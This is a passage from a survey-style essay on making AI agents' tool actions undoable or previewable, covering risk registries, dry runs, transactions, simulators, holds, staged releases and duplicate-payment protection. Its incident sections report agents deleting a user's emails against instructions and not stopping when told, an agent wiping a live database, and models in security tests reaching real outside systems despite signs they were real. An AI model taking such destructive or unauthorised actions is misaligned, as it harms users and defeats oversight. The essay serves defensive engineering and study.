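Rules may also forbid an available inverse. Kang and colleagues use baggage changes as their example of an action that can undo itself on the same reservation, but under the policy in *τ²-Bench*, a customer can add checked bags but not remove them. According to the same policy, the software doesn't check the airline's rules for cancellations. A cancellation can therefore go through even when the agent had no right to make it, so a successful call doesn't prove that the principal was entitled to the undo.

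Waghmare and Sufi's classifier takes a tool's arguments into account. It starts from the tool's broadest effect and lowers the class only if the arguments match a narrow, explicitly described form. It treats tools it doesn't recognise as R4 unless a trusted description supplies a lower class. A database query doesn't qualify as R0 just because it begins with SELECT, the command for reading, since such a query can call functions that change data. The classifier gave the expected result in all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi had derived the expected results from the same rules, so the checks show only that the program follows the rules.

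Earlier steps in a session can also change an action's label. Fetching a web page is normally R0, but a web address can carry information out. Once an agent has read data, Waghmare and Sufi's session guard raises to R4 any call that could send data outside, unless every destination is on an approved list.

Because backups and permissions differ between installations, Waghmare and Sufi let an operator lower some actions to R1 if the harness saves the old state first. The operator must specify what to save, how to restore it and how long to keep it, and the action keeps its original class if saving fails. Operators cannot lower the class of disclosures this way. Hsu and colleagues assess only complete deployments, including the model version, harness, tools, credentials and responsible owner. They point out that an agent with read-only access in a sandbox poses a different risk from the same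 product with access to live systems. Their approach is more accurate, but somebody has to reassess the agent whenever one of these parts changes significantly. Labeling tools by name takes less work and is a reasonable default if the labels assume the worst case.

### A review of 150 tools

Waghmare and Sufi's registry covers tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting tools to agents. They drafted its labels with help from AI, and Sufi then reviewed 150 of them, leaving two payment tools unrated for lack of evidence. Sufi's ratings of the other 148 tools matched the registry for 75, were higher for 67 and lower for six.

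The 50.7% match rate is weak evidence of the registry's accuracy, since neither set of labels is known to be correct. Sufi, one of the registry's two authors, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI system had proposed them. Some of the proposals were wrong. For example, the AI system rated a browser search tool R0 because it had overlooked an option that writes the results to a file.

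The sample also understates agreement across the registry. It included all 31 tools labelled R1 and all 18 labelled R2, but only 34 of the 333 labelled R0. Sufi agreed with 28 of those 34 R0 labels and 30 of the 34 sampled R4 labels, but with only one of the 31 R1 labels. Weighting each class by its size in the registry would raise the match rate to about 74%.

Of the 31 tools that the registry called restorable, Sufi moved 15 to R2, ten to R3 and five to R4. Waghmare and Sufi attribute differences in the review to assumptions about who can carry out the recovery, whether to count possible failures, and whether outsiders see the change. This evidence suggests that people can agree fairly well on which tools only read data and which take irreversible actions. Assigning tools to the middle classes, where an agent might gain some freedom to act alone, depends on facts that a tool's description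 often omits.

### Disclosure and notification

Waghmare and Sufi rate an action R4 if it involves intended delivery to outsiders, and they disregard incidental notices. This distinction does not settle every case.

Booking a hotel room could be R2 or R4, because the hotel needs the traveller's name and dates to provide the room. The booking is R4 if sharing those details counts as intended disclosure, and R2 if it is incidental to the reservation. Counting every notice as disclosure would put most bookings and invitations in R4, and an agent could make none of them alone. But if reviewers disregarded notices, an agent could send a calendar invitation headed "Redundancy talks", since the organiser can delete the event.

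In POLAR, the person who writes each entry makes this decision. In the retail part of *τ²-Bench*, a customer who asks to return goods receives an email with instructions, and POLAR's entry for the return tool records an external effect, which scores 0. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rule, the email would probably count as incidental, and the classification would depend on whether the shop could cancel the return.

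A test based on what the recipients of a notice learn and what they could do with it would be more useful than one based on the principal's intention, because recipients learn the same thing whether or not anyone meant to tell them. A hotel can do little harm with the dates of a cancelled stay, but employees who read the words "Redundancy talks" may start looking for other jobs. The harness would have to examine the text and the list of recipients to distinguish these cases.

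## What it means to rehearse an action

A rehearsal is any procedure that shows an action's likely effect before the action takes place. A simple example is a harness that reads an invitation and its list of recipients before sending it. An action is rehearsable if some rehearsal would reveal the errors that matter, so the right rehearsal depends on what could go wrong. A draft of the email to Ms Lind would show that the agent had promised the wrong amount, but not that the address belonged to another customer.

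Fidelity is how closely a rehearsal's outcome matches the real action's. It needs to be high only where errors would matter. A preview of the email may use the wrong font as long as the recipient and the text are right. If it shows the wrong recipient, the shop may be worse off than with no preview, because the owner will stop looking for mistakes. *Quo Vadis, World Modeling?* (2026), a survey of systems that stand in for the real world while an agent plans or learns, says that "confidently wrong ones can be worse than none".

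Suppose the shop's owner asks the agent to delete 40 test orders that a developer placed before the shop opened. The test orders have no customer account, so the agent writes a command that deletes every order without one:

`DELETE FROM orders WHERE customer_id IS NULL`

However, customers can also buy as guests, and the shop has taken 39,960 guest orders, so the command matches 40,000 rows. Whether a rehearsal exposes the mistake depends on the type of rehearsal.

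### Checking a command without running it

A static check examines the text of a command, and sometimes looks up facts about the system, without executing anything. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) presents a static check for shell commands, the typed instructions agents often use to operate a computer, and tests it on 9,930 of them. A fifth were valid commands from a human-edited collection. The rest each contained a planted error: a program that didn't exist, broken syntax, or an option that the program didn't accept.

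The check has the shell parse the command, confirms that the program is installed and compares the options with the program's help pages. It typically takes less than three milliseconds. It caught 95.8% of the invalid commands and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones.

The syntax and program checks caught every planted error of the kinds they test for, half of the total, and never flagged a valid command. All 198 false alarms came from the option check, because the software had failed to extract some genuine options from the help pages. When Althoubi made the check ignore one ambiguous style of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and the check caught just as many errors. But none of the planted errors used that style, so the benchmark could not have shown a loss. Althoubi suggests blocking commands that fail the syntax or program check and only warning about suspicious options.

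That advice looks even better for ordinary use, where most commands are valid. If 50 of an agent's 1,000 commands were invalid, the full check would catch about 48 of them but also flag 95 valid ones, so about two thirds of its alarms would be false.

A valid command can still be harmful. Althoubi's check tests whether a command can run as written, not whether the intended change is correct. A similar check for databases would pass the shop's deletion, because the syntax is right and the table and column exist. Simple safety rules would pass it too. Madden (2026), in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, describes a rule in the database toolkit Prisma 8 that rejects any deletion without a WHERE clause, the part that limits which rows it affects. That rule would allow the shop's deletion because it has a WHERE clause, even though the clause is wrong.

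*StateMirror* (2026) proposes a broader check for coding agents. The check lists the conditions a tool call depends on, such as a file existing or a package being available, and tests each against the current state of the workspace. The shop's agent assumed that only test orders lack an account. The check would catch this mistake if the list included that assumption, but the assumption is much harder to derive from the command than a table name is.

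### Dry runs and previews

In a dry run, the real system reports what it would do without doing it. Engineers who describe their servers and databases in configuration files use dry runs routinely. Terraform, a widely used tool for this work, can compare the files with what already exists and produce a plan listing everything it would create, change or destroy. An engineer who meant to change a label but sees that the plan would destroy a database can cancel it before anything changes.

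This kind of plan doesn't show whether anyone still needs the data in that database, or whether a new server will handle its traffic. Some details, such as a new machine's address, are unknown until the cloud provider creates the machine.

Kubernetes, a system for running programs across many machines, offers a dry run on the server. The server puts a request through its normal checks, fills in default values and returns the result without saving it. This can show that the request breaks a local rule, which a check on the engineer's computer might miss. But Kubernetes starts a program only after it has saved the request, so the dry run can't show whether the program will crash on startup.

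For the shop's deletion, the agent can replace DELETE with a command that counts the rows matching the same condition. A count of 40,000 would reveal the mistake to anyone who knows there should be 40. If the owner had only asked the agent to "clear out the test orders", the number might not look wrong, and a sample of the rows, with real customers' names and addresses, would be more useful. The count also leaves out related records, such as invoice lines and delivery records, that some databases delete along with an order.

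A preview is most useful when the approval covers only what the preview showed. According to Madden, older database tools had an option to accept any data loss a command caused. Prisma 8 lists each destructive operation when it updates a database, and the user's confirmation applies only to those operations. If the shop's harness worked the same way, an owner's approval to delete 40 orders would not cover deleting 40,000.

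### Running the action in a copy

The agent can also carry out the whole action on a separate system or a copy of the database. Many companies keep a staging system for this, and some database systems can make a fresh copy for each task. *Introducing Consort* (2026) describes a framework in which coding agents test their work on such copies instead of on invented data. Each copy shares its stored data with the original until one of them changes, so copying a large database takes about as long as copying a small one.

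On a recent copy of the shop's full database, the command would delete 40,000 orders and everything attached to them, and a test that printed last month's sales would show almost none. The same command would delete exactly 40 rows on a staging database that held only the developer's test orders, and every test would pass.

Rehearsing an action often requires copying more than a database. *Agentic Data Environments* (2026) gives the example of an agent that inspects a database from a running Python program. Copying only the database leaves the program with outdated information about it in memory, while copying only the program lets experimental changes reach the shared database. *TClone* (2026) avoids such mismatches by copying an entire running desktop, including its files, open programs and memory, so that an agent can try an action in the copy and discard the result.

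Even a complete copy of the shop's computers leaves out the outside services they connect to. Suppose the shop's software emails a customer whenever it deletes an order. If the copy stays connected to the mail service, rehearsing the deletion sends thousands of real emails. Disconnecting the copy prevents this, but also hides the fact that the real deletion would send them. A dummy service that records messages without sending them solves both problems, but somebody has to build or configure one for each outside service.

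Trying a change on a copy of a production database shows whether the change works on the data as it stood when it was copied. No customers use the copy, so the trial can't show, for example, that the change would block payments for ten minutes on a busy afternoon. Madden therefore goes too far in saying that a planned Prisma service, which will run such trials, will let developers know "with certainty" whether a change is safe.

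### Running the action in a transaction

A transaction lets an agent rehearse on the live data. The agent opens a transaction, runs the deletion and sees that it affected 40,000 rows. It can then check what is left, and whether the deletion also removed any invoice lines, before deciding whether to commit. In many database systems, other users still see the old rows until the agent commits. Rolling back the transaction restores the orders.

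Rehearsing on the live data avoids the risk that a copy is outdated or too small. If the result is right, the agent commits the exact change it inspected, whereas after a trial in a copy it has to run the command again, and the outcome may differ.

A rollback can't unsend emails that the shop's software sends while the transaction is open, though a harness can sometimes hold them until the commit. A rollback also works only if the tool leaves the transaction open, which the SQLite tool didn't do because it committed its change before reporting success.

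Time is also a constraint, because an open transaction can lock the rows it has changed and make other programs wait to change them. A model may take several seconds to inspect the result, and a human reviewer may take hours. Database branches avoid this wait by letting work on the main database continue. With *Zeta-Lite* (2026), a database that runs in a web browser, an agent can fork the whole database, work on the branch, inspect the outcome and then either merge or drop the branch. The longer the agent keeps the branch, however, the more the main database may have changed by the time of the merge. *BranchBench* (2026) reports that existing branching methods were designed for occasional use and become slow and expensive at the scale its researchers expect from agents.

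### Simulation by a model

When no dry run or copy exists, a language model can predict how a tool would respond. ToolEmu, an early system of this kind introduced by Ruan and colleagues in 2023, used GPT-4 to simulate tools such as email and banking software. This let researchers look for dangerous behaviour in agents without building the tools or risking real accounts. ToolEmu tested agents in advance and did not give them previews of actions they were about to take.

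*Gecko* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates tool calls while an agent is working on a task. It first checks each proposed call against fixed rules, such as that every required argument is present. A helper model then looks for errors of meaning, such as a company's name where the tool expects its stock symbol. If the call passes, the model invents a plausible response and updates a written summary of the task's state.

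After the agent's attempt, a judge model compares the summary with a checklist of what the user wanted. In one example, the user wants a new folder inside "document", but the judge finds that the agent created it beside "document". The agent receives this feedback and tries again from the same starting point. Once an attempt passes, its plan is used to guide an agent with real tools.

The method raised GPT-4o's score on BFCLv3, a tool-calling benchmark, from 76.93% to 84.62%, and Gemini 3.0 Pro's from 79.97% to 85.19%. But Gecko only provides advice and does not block actions. The agent with real tools does not have to follow the plan, and if every simulated attempt fails, it acts without one.

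The rule-based check caught every violation of a tool's formal specification, but the helper models caught only 63% to 71% of errors of meaning, the kind of error in the shop's deletion. Zhang and colleagues also tested the judge on attempts with known outcomes. It correctly identified 96.7% of successful attempts with responses from real tools and 91.3% with simulated responses. It correctly identified 87.5% of failures with either kind of response.

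A model can predict a tool's response correctly but get the resulting state wrong. In *EnvSimBench*, Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the exact state of a software environment, a tool call and the tool's program code, and asked them to predict the response and the resulting state. When the call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly in 97% to 100% of cases. Accuracy fell sharply when the call changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted the full state correctly in 22% of cases with one or two changes, 8.5% with three to six and 4% with seven or more. With three to six changes, it still predicted the response correctly in 76.5% of cases.

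The scoring is strict, since one wrong detail makes the whole state wrong. Some details, such as the time on the computer's clock, may not be in the material the model receives, and the models answered without extended reasoning. Even so, they did worst at predicting changes, which are what a rehearsal has to show.

In the shop example, a model that has never seen the orders can't count the guests who have bought something. Because the request mentions 40 test orders, the model may well predict that the command will delete 40 rows.

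Simulations improve when they draw on real systems. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) wanted to know how a new OpenAI model would behave as a coding agent without letting it act on live systems. They used about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent, Codex, and had GPT-5.4 simulate the tools' responses. To test how realistic the simulation was, they gave another GPT-5.4-based model a real and a simulated continuation of the same session and had it pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time at first, and 49.5% of the time after the researchers improved the simulator, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

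The improved simulator could consult the original session, past tool calls and their responses, and read-only versions of network services. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time. Much of its simulation was therefore closer to running the action in a copy than to having a model predict the result.

The test also measures only whether a response is plausible, while an agent needs a preview to be accurate. If the shop's simulator returned "40 rows deleted", nobody could tell from that response alone that it was false. *MCP-Persona* (2026) checks accuracy more directly by giving simulated and real tools the same starting state and comparing their responses. This isolates errors in the simulated tool's logic, but in practice a simulator also needs the correct starting state, which for the shop includes the guest orders.

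### Judging what a preview shows

A perfect preview helps an agent only if the agent can interpret it. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model*, tested this on 360 everyday computer tasks. At each step, a model proposed three actions and a judge, the same model with different instructions, chose one. In some runs, the researchers saved the state of the virtual machine, carried out each action, took screenshots of the results and restored the saved state, so the judge could see what each action would do before choosing.

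The pictures helped agents that had no tutorial for the task, but made almost no difference to agents that had one. With a tutorial and 50 steps allowed, the strongest model, Qwen3.8-27B, completed 71.0% of the tasks without the pictures and between 70.1% and 72.3% with them, depending on how many steps ahead they showed. Nguyen and colleagues traced many of the remaining failures to the judge, which often could not determine from the pictures whether the agent was making progress or had finished.

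The benchmark counts completed tasks and does not measure how often a preview prevents a destructive mistake. Such a mistake may be easier to see than slow progress. Still, a harness shouldn't rely on the agent's judgement when a simple rule will do, such as "stop if the number of rows is above 40".

### When the situation changes after the rehearsal

Even a correct preview can be out of date by the time the agent acts. *Atomicity for Agents* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from the *Forbes* home page. An agent looks at the page to decide where to click. While the model is still working, an advertisement appears over the spot it chooses, and the click opens the advertiser's site. Jiang and colleagues reduced this risk by checking the page for changes immediately before each click. A change can still go unnoticed, but only if it happens in roughly the last tenth of a second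 before the click, rather than at any point over several seconds.

A database can close the gap between checking a record and changing it by doing both in one step. In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) compared ways of protecting sixteen operations, such as deleting a file or granting someone access, while another program changed the same records. When software checked the record and then wrote to it in a separate step, 45.5% of the writes were unsafe, the same as with no check. The researchers forced the other program's change into the gap, so the result shows that a separate check gives no protection when a harmful change arrives at that moment, but not how often this happens in practice.

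Including the conditions in the write itself produced no unsafe writes in 3,520 trials. Refusing to write if the record had changed at all was equally safe, but it blocked 80% of the writes in trials where the change was harmless or irrelevant. Including the conditions protects only against hazards that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards outside the stated conditions, and the method prevented none of them.

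The harness should also keep its own record of what the agent saw. In tests that relied on the version number the model reported, some models gave the wrong one, and unsafe writes followed in 4.9% of decisions. There were no unsafe writes when the tests used the harness's own record.

How a command identifies its target also matters. Althoubi tested edits to program files after the text had moved by one line. Edits that named line numbers silently damaged 99.1% of the files. Edits that quoted the text to be replaced and required an exact match never changed the wrong place, and they failed with an error when they found no match. The shop can similarly save the numbers of the 40 orders the owner approved and delete only those, so that an order a guest places in the meantime isn't deleted.

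### Missing scale and missing people

The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission* reports that Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, tried the open-source agent OpenClaw for weeks on a test inbox, where it worked well. She then told it to suggest what to delete from her real inbox and to do nothing until she approved. In February 2026, she described how it had started deleting emails from that inbox.

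The real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software condenses the earlier conversation to make room for more. According to Yue, whose account Willison (2026) reproduced, compaction dropped the instruction to wait. A screenshot shows the agent continuing after she told it to stop, and she had to run to her computer to halt it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* says more cautiously that the agent "attempted to delete" emails.

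The weeks of testing gave Yue good evidence about small inboxes. But the failure came from a part of the software that runs only when there is a lot of text, so more testing with the same small inbox would probably not have revealed it, though testing on a copy of the real inbox could have. When software behaves differently above a certain size, a rehearsal has to reproduce the real scale.

People are much harder to reproduce in a rehearsal. A preview of the shop's deletion can list every order, but it can't show that the accountant needs them for the tax return, or how many guests will telephone about a missing parcel. Williams and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit. They simulated only the model's next response, so they may have missed how users and the model adapt to each other, although simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in early trials. Their forecasts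 estimate how often a model misbehaves across many conversations, where individual reactions may average out, so they are little help in predicting one person's reaction, such as whether Ms Lind will accept an apology.

### Mistaking a real system for a test

A rehearsal can do damage if it runs in the wrong place. In July 2026 a developer reported that a Claude Opus 5 coding agent had wiped a personal website's live database while repairing the database's structure. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), the agent ran a Prisma command that compares two versions of a database's structure.

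Madden explains that earlier versions of Prisma planned changes using a "shadow database", a disposable database in which Prisma replayed past changes. Prisma emptied it at the start of every run without asking. The agent had given Prisma the live database's address as that of the shadow database, so Prisma dropped all 22 tables.

Antipov (2026) reports in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* that the site lost its users, their reviews and nearly 130 entries about software tools. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. Antipov lists dry runs among the recommended protections, but in this case the destructive command was itself a planning step. A harness that approved every command described as a comparison or a plan would have allowed it.

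Prisma 8 plans changes by comparing two written descriptions of the database, without connecting to one. It also stores a marker in each database that records its current version, and applies a change only if it was written for that version. Madden works on the product and has an interest in praising it, but the reasoning is sound. Planning that needs no disposable database removes the risk that someone will specify the wrong database for it.

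In September 2026 Anthropic described a more serious confusion in four incidents where its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. According to their instructions, the models were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) treated the first three cases mainly as an operational failure, in which the models believed what their instructions told them. The September account concludes that the models also discounted strong evidence that the systems were real and pursued the task recklessly. When researchers replayed the most worrying case with clearer signs that the surroundings were real, the model's behaviour hardly changed, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

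Developers have a reason to make tests hard to recognise, since a model may behave differently if it detects a test. In the study by Williams and colleagues, a model that examined records of conventional tests identified at least 98.9% of them as tests. But the more closely a test resembles the real world, the less reliably an agent can distinguish the two by appearance.

An agent's belief that it is in a test is therefore a poor safeguard. According to Anthropic's July account, checking every route to the internet before the tests began would have helped expose the problem sooner. Similarly, before the shop rehearses a deletion, it can give the agent a password that works only on the copy and confirm that the live database rejects it.

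## Combining the two properties, and how holding or saving state changes them

An undo lets the principal correct an action afterwards, and a rehearsal gives the principal information while they can still change the plan. An action can allow both, only one, or neither.

| | A rehearsal would reveal the errors that matter | No rehearsal would reveal them |
|---|---|---|
| The principal can undo the action | Editing a file under version control. The agent can compare the two versions before saving and restore the old one later. | Changing how many requests the shop's live web server handles at once. The old number is easy to restore, but only real traffic shows whether the new one is too low. |
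| The principal cannot undo the action | Deleting files permanently. The agent can list them first, but nobody can bring them back. | Sending Ms Lind an apology. Nobody can preview her reaction, and she can't unread the message. |

No study discussed in this section contains this table. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) comes closest because it sorts effects by whether they can be reversed and whether software can postpone them.

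Neither property guarantees the other. An agent can have a complete list of deleted files and still be unable to restore them, or have a perfect version history and still not know which edit was wrong. But if the principal can restore the old state exactly and nobody else notices the change, the agent can rehearse the action by doing it, looking at the result and undoing it. That doesn't work for the web server, because trying the change on real customers is the same as making it. Only the server's setting is reversible, since customers who gave up while the site was slow may not return.

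An action's place in the table also depends on how developers build the tools. If the "delete" tool moves files to a folder and erases them after 30 days, the principal can undo a deletion until then. Developers can change an action's place by saving the old state first, holding an effect until checks pass, delaying it so that someone can cancel it, or releasing it in small stages.

### Saving the old state first

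*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) describes an agent system with a recovery component called Chronicle. Before the agent overwrites or deletes a file or changes a configuration, Chronicle copies the current contents and metadata. It links the copy to the action, the time and the decision that allowed the action. The user can later order a rollback. The agent cannot alter the copies.

Chronicle keeps 100 copies by default, for up to 30 days. If an agent overwrote 150 files in an afternoon, the first 50 copies would be gone by evening, so the limit matters most when an agent makes many mistakes quickly.

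A saved copy also restores only what it contains. In *Cordon*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) scripted five tasks in which an agent takes a bad step, then tested whether the work could continue after a rollback. With Git's restore command, the work could not continue in any of 15 trials. The command left a median of 73 differences from the original files, mostly because Git had never tracked the affected files. A more thorough Git procedure that also removed untracked files succeeded in 12 trials, but failed when the bad step had changed a file's permissions in a way that Git doesn't restore. Cordon's rollback succeeded in all 15 and took a median of about four milliseconds. It was fast because the agent had worked in a separate copy, which Cordon discarded.

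### Holding an effect until checks pass

A long-running program periodically saves its state in a checkpoint so that it can restart from there after a crash, but restarting doesn't undo an effect that has already left the system. Researchers who study crash recovery call this the output commit problem. *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, by Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues, explains it with devices that can't take back their output, such as a printer or, as in Gray's work, a cash machine.

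Suppose the program orders a payout, crashes and restarts from a checkpoint made before the order. The customer now has money that the program has no record of paying. To prevent this, before sending anything out, the system must make sure it can recover the state it is sending from. An early patent, *Optimistic recovery in a distributed processing system*, allows a message to leave once the system has logged, on storage that survives a crash, every earlier message that led to it. Waiting for this logging delays each output.

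This rule ensures that the program has a record of what it sent, but not that the message was correct. Systems for AI agents therefore add further conditions for releasing an effect.

Atomix is one such system. Mohammadi and colleagues describe an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car and then emails a confirmation. If the agent sends the email and a reservation then fails, the recipient has a confirmation for a trip that isn't fully booked. To prevent this, a developer wraps each tool in an adapter, a short piece of code that declares what a call affects and how Atomix should treat it.

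| Kind of effect | While the agent works | On commit | On abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local change that can wait, such as writing a file | Atomix holds the change and reports it to the agent as staged | Atomix applies it | Atomix discards it |
| Reversible outside effect, such as a hotel reservation | The call runs at once and returns the hotel's real confirmation | The reservation stands | Atomix cancels it, perhaps for a fee |
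| Irreversible effect, such as an email | Atomix holds the call and reports it to the agent as queued | Atomix sends the email | Atomix discards it |

The software that coordinates the agents first has to seal the transaction, declaring that no more reads or effects will follow. If another one arrives anyway, Atomix aborts. All earlier work on the same resources must also have finished. Atomix numbers the work in order and keeps a marker for each resource *r*, called its frontier. A transaction *T* may commit only if

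frontier(*r*) ≥ *e*(*T*) for every resource *r* that *T* read or affected,

where *e*(*T*) is the highest number among *T*'s reads and effects. Suppose two agents are changing the same booking, in transactions numbered 7 and 8. Transaction 8 has to wait until 7 has committed or aborted. If 7 changed something that 8 had read, Atomix aborts 8 and its agent must try again.

These conditions concern order and completeness. They don't show that the email has the right address or that the traveller wants the trip. Developers can add a check for these things that runs just before the commit, but they have to write it themselves.

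Aborting a transaction also has limits beyond those of compensation. If a transaction contains two emails, Atomix sends them one after the other. If the second fails, Atomix can't recall the first and can only record that it was sent. Mohammadi and colleagues point out that software running above the tools can't solve this unless the outside services offer a way to commit together.

One test of the hold used 500 emails that should not have gone out, for example because a tool had failed or the agent had abandoned the plan. Atomix sent none of them, while all 500 went out without transactions. A saga, which relies on compensating afterwards, let 400 through, and restoring a checkpoint and retrying let 200 through. In a matching test, every method delivered 500 valid emails. Two older techniques also stopped all the invalid emails, but they needed 30 to 50 lines of code for each tool, compared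 with 17 for Atomix.

A gate that opens only on commit should stop every email when the transaction aborts, so the perfect score mainly confirms that the software works. The researchers supplied the reason to abort in each trial, so the test doesn't measure how often someone would notice a wrong email in ordinary use. The result also depends on the adapter labeling email correctly. When the label was wrong, 300 of the 500 emails were still sent.

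In another test, each tool call had a 30% chance of an injected fault. GPT-4.1 with Atomix completed 17 of 30 retail tasks from τ-bench, the predecessor of *τ²-Bench*, without leaving stray or duplicate effects. With most alternatives, it completed at most two. When the system restored a checkpoint and replayed the work, it completed 16, practically the same as with Atomix, although that method had let many invalid emails through in the other test.

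### Checking the whole task before release

Cordon treats a whole task as one transaction. The agent changes files in a separate working copy and sees its own changes there. Outgoing messages wait in an outbox, where each entry records the recipient, the content, the earlier results the content depends on, and the agent's authority to send it.

Chen and colleagues give the example of an agent that investigates a breakdown. It reads logs that happen to contain a secret key, summarises them and prepares a message for the team's Slack channel. Each step is normal, but together they may disclose the key. Cordon traces the message back to the logs and can block it even if the summary no longer contains the exact key.

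If the task passes the checks, Cordon writes a manifest that lists the file changes, deletions and waiting messages. It then applies the approved file changes and releases the messages separately. After a crash, it uses the manifest to finish the file changes or roll them back. If a message may already have gone out, Cordon doesn't send it again unless it has evidence that the first attempt failed. If the task fails the checks, Cordon discards the working copy and cancels the waiting messages.

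Working in a copy also lets an agent rehearse its actions. In one test, a cleanup command stayed within the folder the agent was allowed to change, but deleted far more files than the policy permitted. Because the deletions had happened only in the working copy, Cordon could count and discard them.

When Chen and colleagues tested 45 risky workflows, an ordinary agent completed the harmful action in all of them. Defences modelled on existing products stopped 14 in time, detected five too late and missed 26. Cordon stopped all 45. However, the researchers built the workflows from five kinds of risk that Cordon's rules were designed to catch, such as derived secrets and mass deletions, so the result doesn't show how it would handle unanticipated kinds of mistake. On ordinary τ-bench tasks, the agent scored 90.0% with Cordon and 87.5% without it, a difference within the normal variation between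 runs.

A system can also hold an action until the agent has checked the information behind it. In *MemTX*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a support agent that looks up order 841 and notes that the customer is entitled to a refund. The note starts as a draft, and MemTX blocks the refund until it has checked the note's source, its date and any conflicting records. In the researchers' own tests, MemTX had no harmful outcomes with any of five models. But it doesn't confirm that the particular facts behind a refund have passed the checks. Even in its strictest form, it requires only that no unchecked drafts are pending and that at least one record has passed.

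If the note later turns out to be wrong, MemTX withdraws it and any conclusions drawn from it. If a refund has already been paid, MemTX can only log it as "leaked". Even when an action is reversible, MemTX only records that someone should compensate for it and does not carry out the compensation.

Holding an effect works for messages that end a task, such as a confirmation, but not for questions the agent needs answered to continue. If the agent emails Ms Lind to ask for her bank details and the harness holds the email until the task is finished, the agent will never get the details it needs to finish. The situation can also change during a long hold, so the harness should run the checks again just before releasing the effect.

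### Delaying a release and releasing in stages

Unlike a hold, which lasts until a condition is met, a delay ends after a set time. The harness accepts the action, sets a release time, tells the principal what is waiting, and carries out the action unless somebody cancels it. The "undo send" button in an email program usually works this way. It stops a message that hasn't left yet, though it appears to recall a sent one. Railway uses a longer delay, waiting 48 hours before it deletes a storage volume.

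During the delay, the principal can undo the action exactly, because it has not yet had any outside effect. Afterwards, the action is as irreversible as it would have been without the delay. The delay only helps if someone is likely to notice the mistake in time. Ten seconds may be enough for a person who has just clicked "send" and spots a wrong name, but is of little use when an agent sends an email at three in the morning, unless the harness uses the time to run a check.

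In a staged release, the harness carries out a small part of the action, watches for signs of trouble, and then stops or continues with a larger part. For the web server setting, the shop could change one of ten servers and compare it with the other nine. This gets the missing information from real traffic while exposing only some customers to the change. If the changed server slows down, the shop restores the old number.

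Suppose the shop wants to email 40,000 guests and starts with 400 chosen at random. If the email is wrong for one guest in a hundred, the first stage has about a 98% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰) of including at least one of them. If it is wrong for one in ten thousand, the chance is only about 4%. A small first stage is therefore likely to include common errors but miss rare ones. Even a common error will be caught in time only if somebody looks for it or an affected guest complains before the next stage.

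The 400 guests can't unread the email either. Staging makes an irreversible mistake smaller but doesn't make it reversible. It also can't help with an action that has only one part, such as the apology to Ms Lind.

### When a restored agent pays twice

Restoring an agent to a saved state can cause new damage. *ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that transfers 500 dollars to Bob. The agent creates a unique reference number for the payment, and the bank pays. The agent then asks a service run by Bob to confirm receipt, and a malformed reply makes the agent crash. The software restores the agent to the checkpoint before the transfer. The agent now has no record of the payment, so it orders the transfer again with a new reference number. The bank treats this as a new payment, and Bob receives 1,000 dollars in total.

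An ordinary program would usually repeat the same request, which the bank could recognise as a repeat. A language model writes the request again and may produce a different one, even when its randomness setting is zero. Bob could exploit this by causing the crash on purpose.

The researchers tested this with the coding agent Claude Code, running the model Qwen3-32B, and a simulated bank. All ten trials with a restored checkpoint led to a second payment, while none of the ten without a restore did. This small test of one set-up shows that the failure can happen, but not how common it is.

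A restore can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another test, an agent received a manager's single-use approval to delete one customer's data, deleted it, and was then restored to its state before the deletion. Someone could then direct the agent to delete a different customer's data with the same approval. The second deletion worked in both attempts when the server checked only that the approval was genuine, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

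Pausing for approval creates a similar risk. Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested five software frameworks for building agents and found that no two handled restarts the same way. One, CrewAI, repeated completed actions, contrary to its documentation. When several processes resumed the same paused action at once, nearly all of them carried it out, so a single approval could lead to ten payments. Khan prevented this by making each process claim the approval in a shared record before acting, and allowing only one claim to succeed.

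Zheng, Yang and colleagues propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a second model would compare each new call with the log. If the agent repeated a payment under a new reference number, it would receive the recorded reply and no money would move. If the recipient had changed, the software would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of the task. The researchers had not yet built this system, and the second model could misjudge a call. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) suggests a stricter log of every model output and tool response, so that the software can replay them exactly instead of having the model write the request again.

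### How idempotency keys prevent duplicates

A simpler protection is an idempotency key, a unique label that the sender attaches to a request. The service carries out a request with a given key at most once and returns the original result for any repeat. Bob's bank offered this kind of protection, but it failed because the restored agent created a new key when it repeated the request.

Agents need keys even when no checkpoint is restored. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, studied what agents do when a request times out. For example, a payment may have failed, or the request may still be on its way. If the agent looks up the payment, it finds nothing in either case. The agent has to send the request again to finish the task if the payment failed, but if the first request is merely late, the customer pays twice. Li proved that an agent cannot rule out a double payment by checking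 alone unless it knows the longest possible delay.

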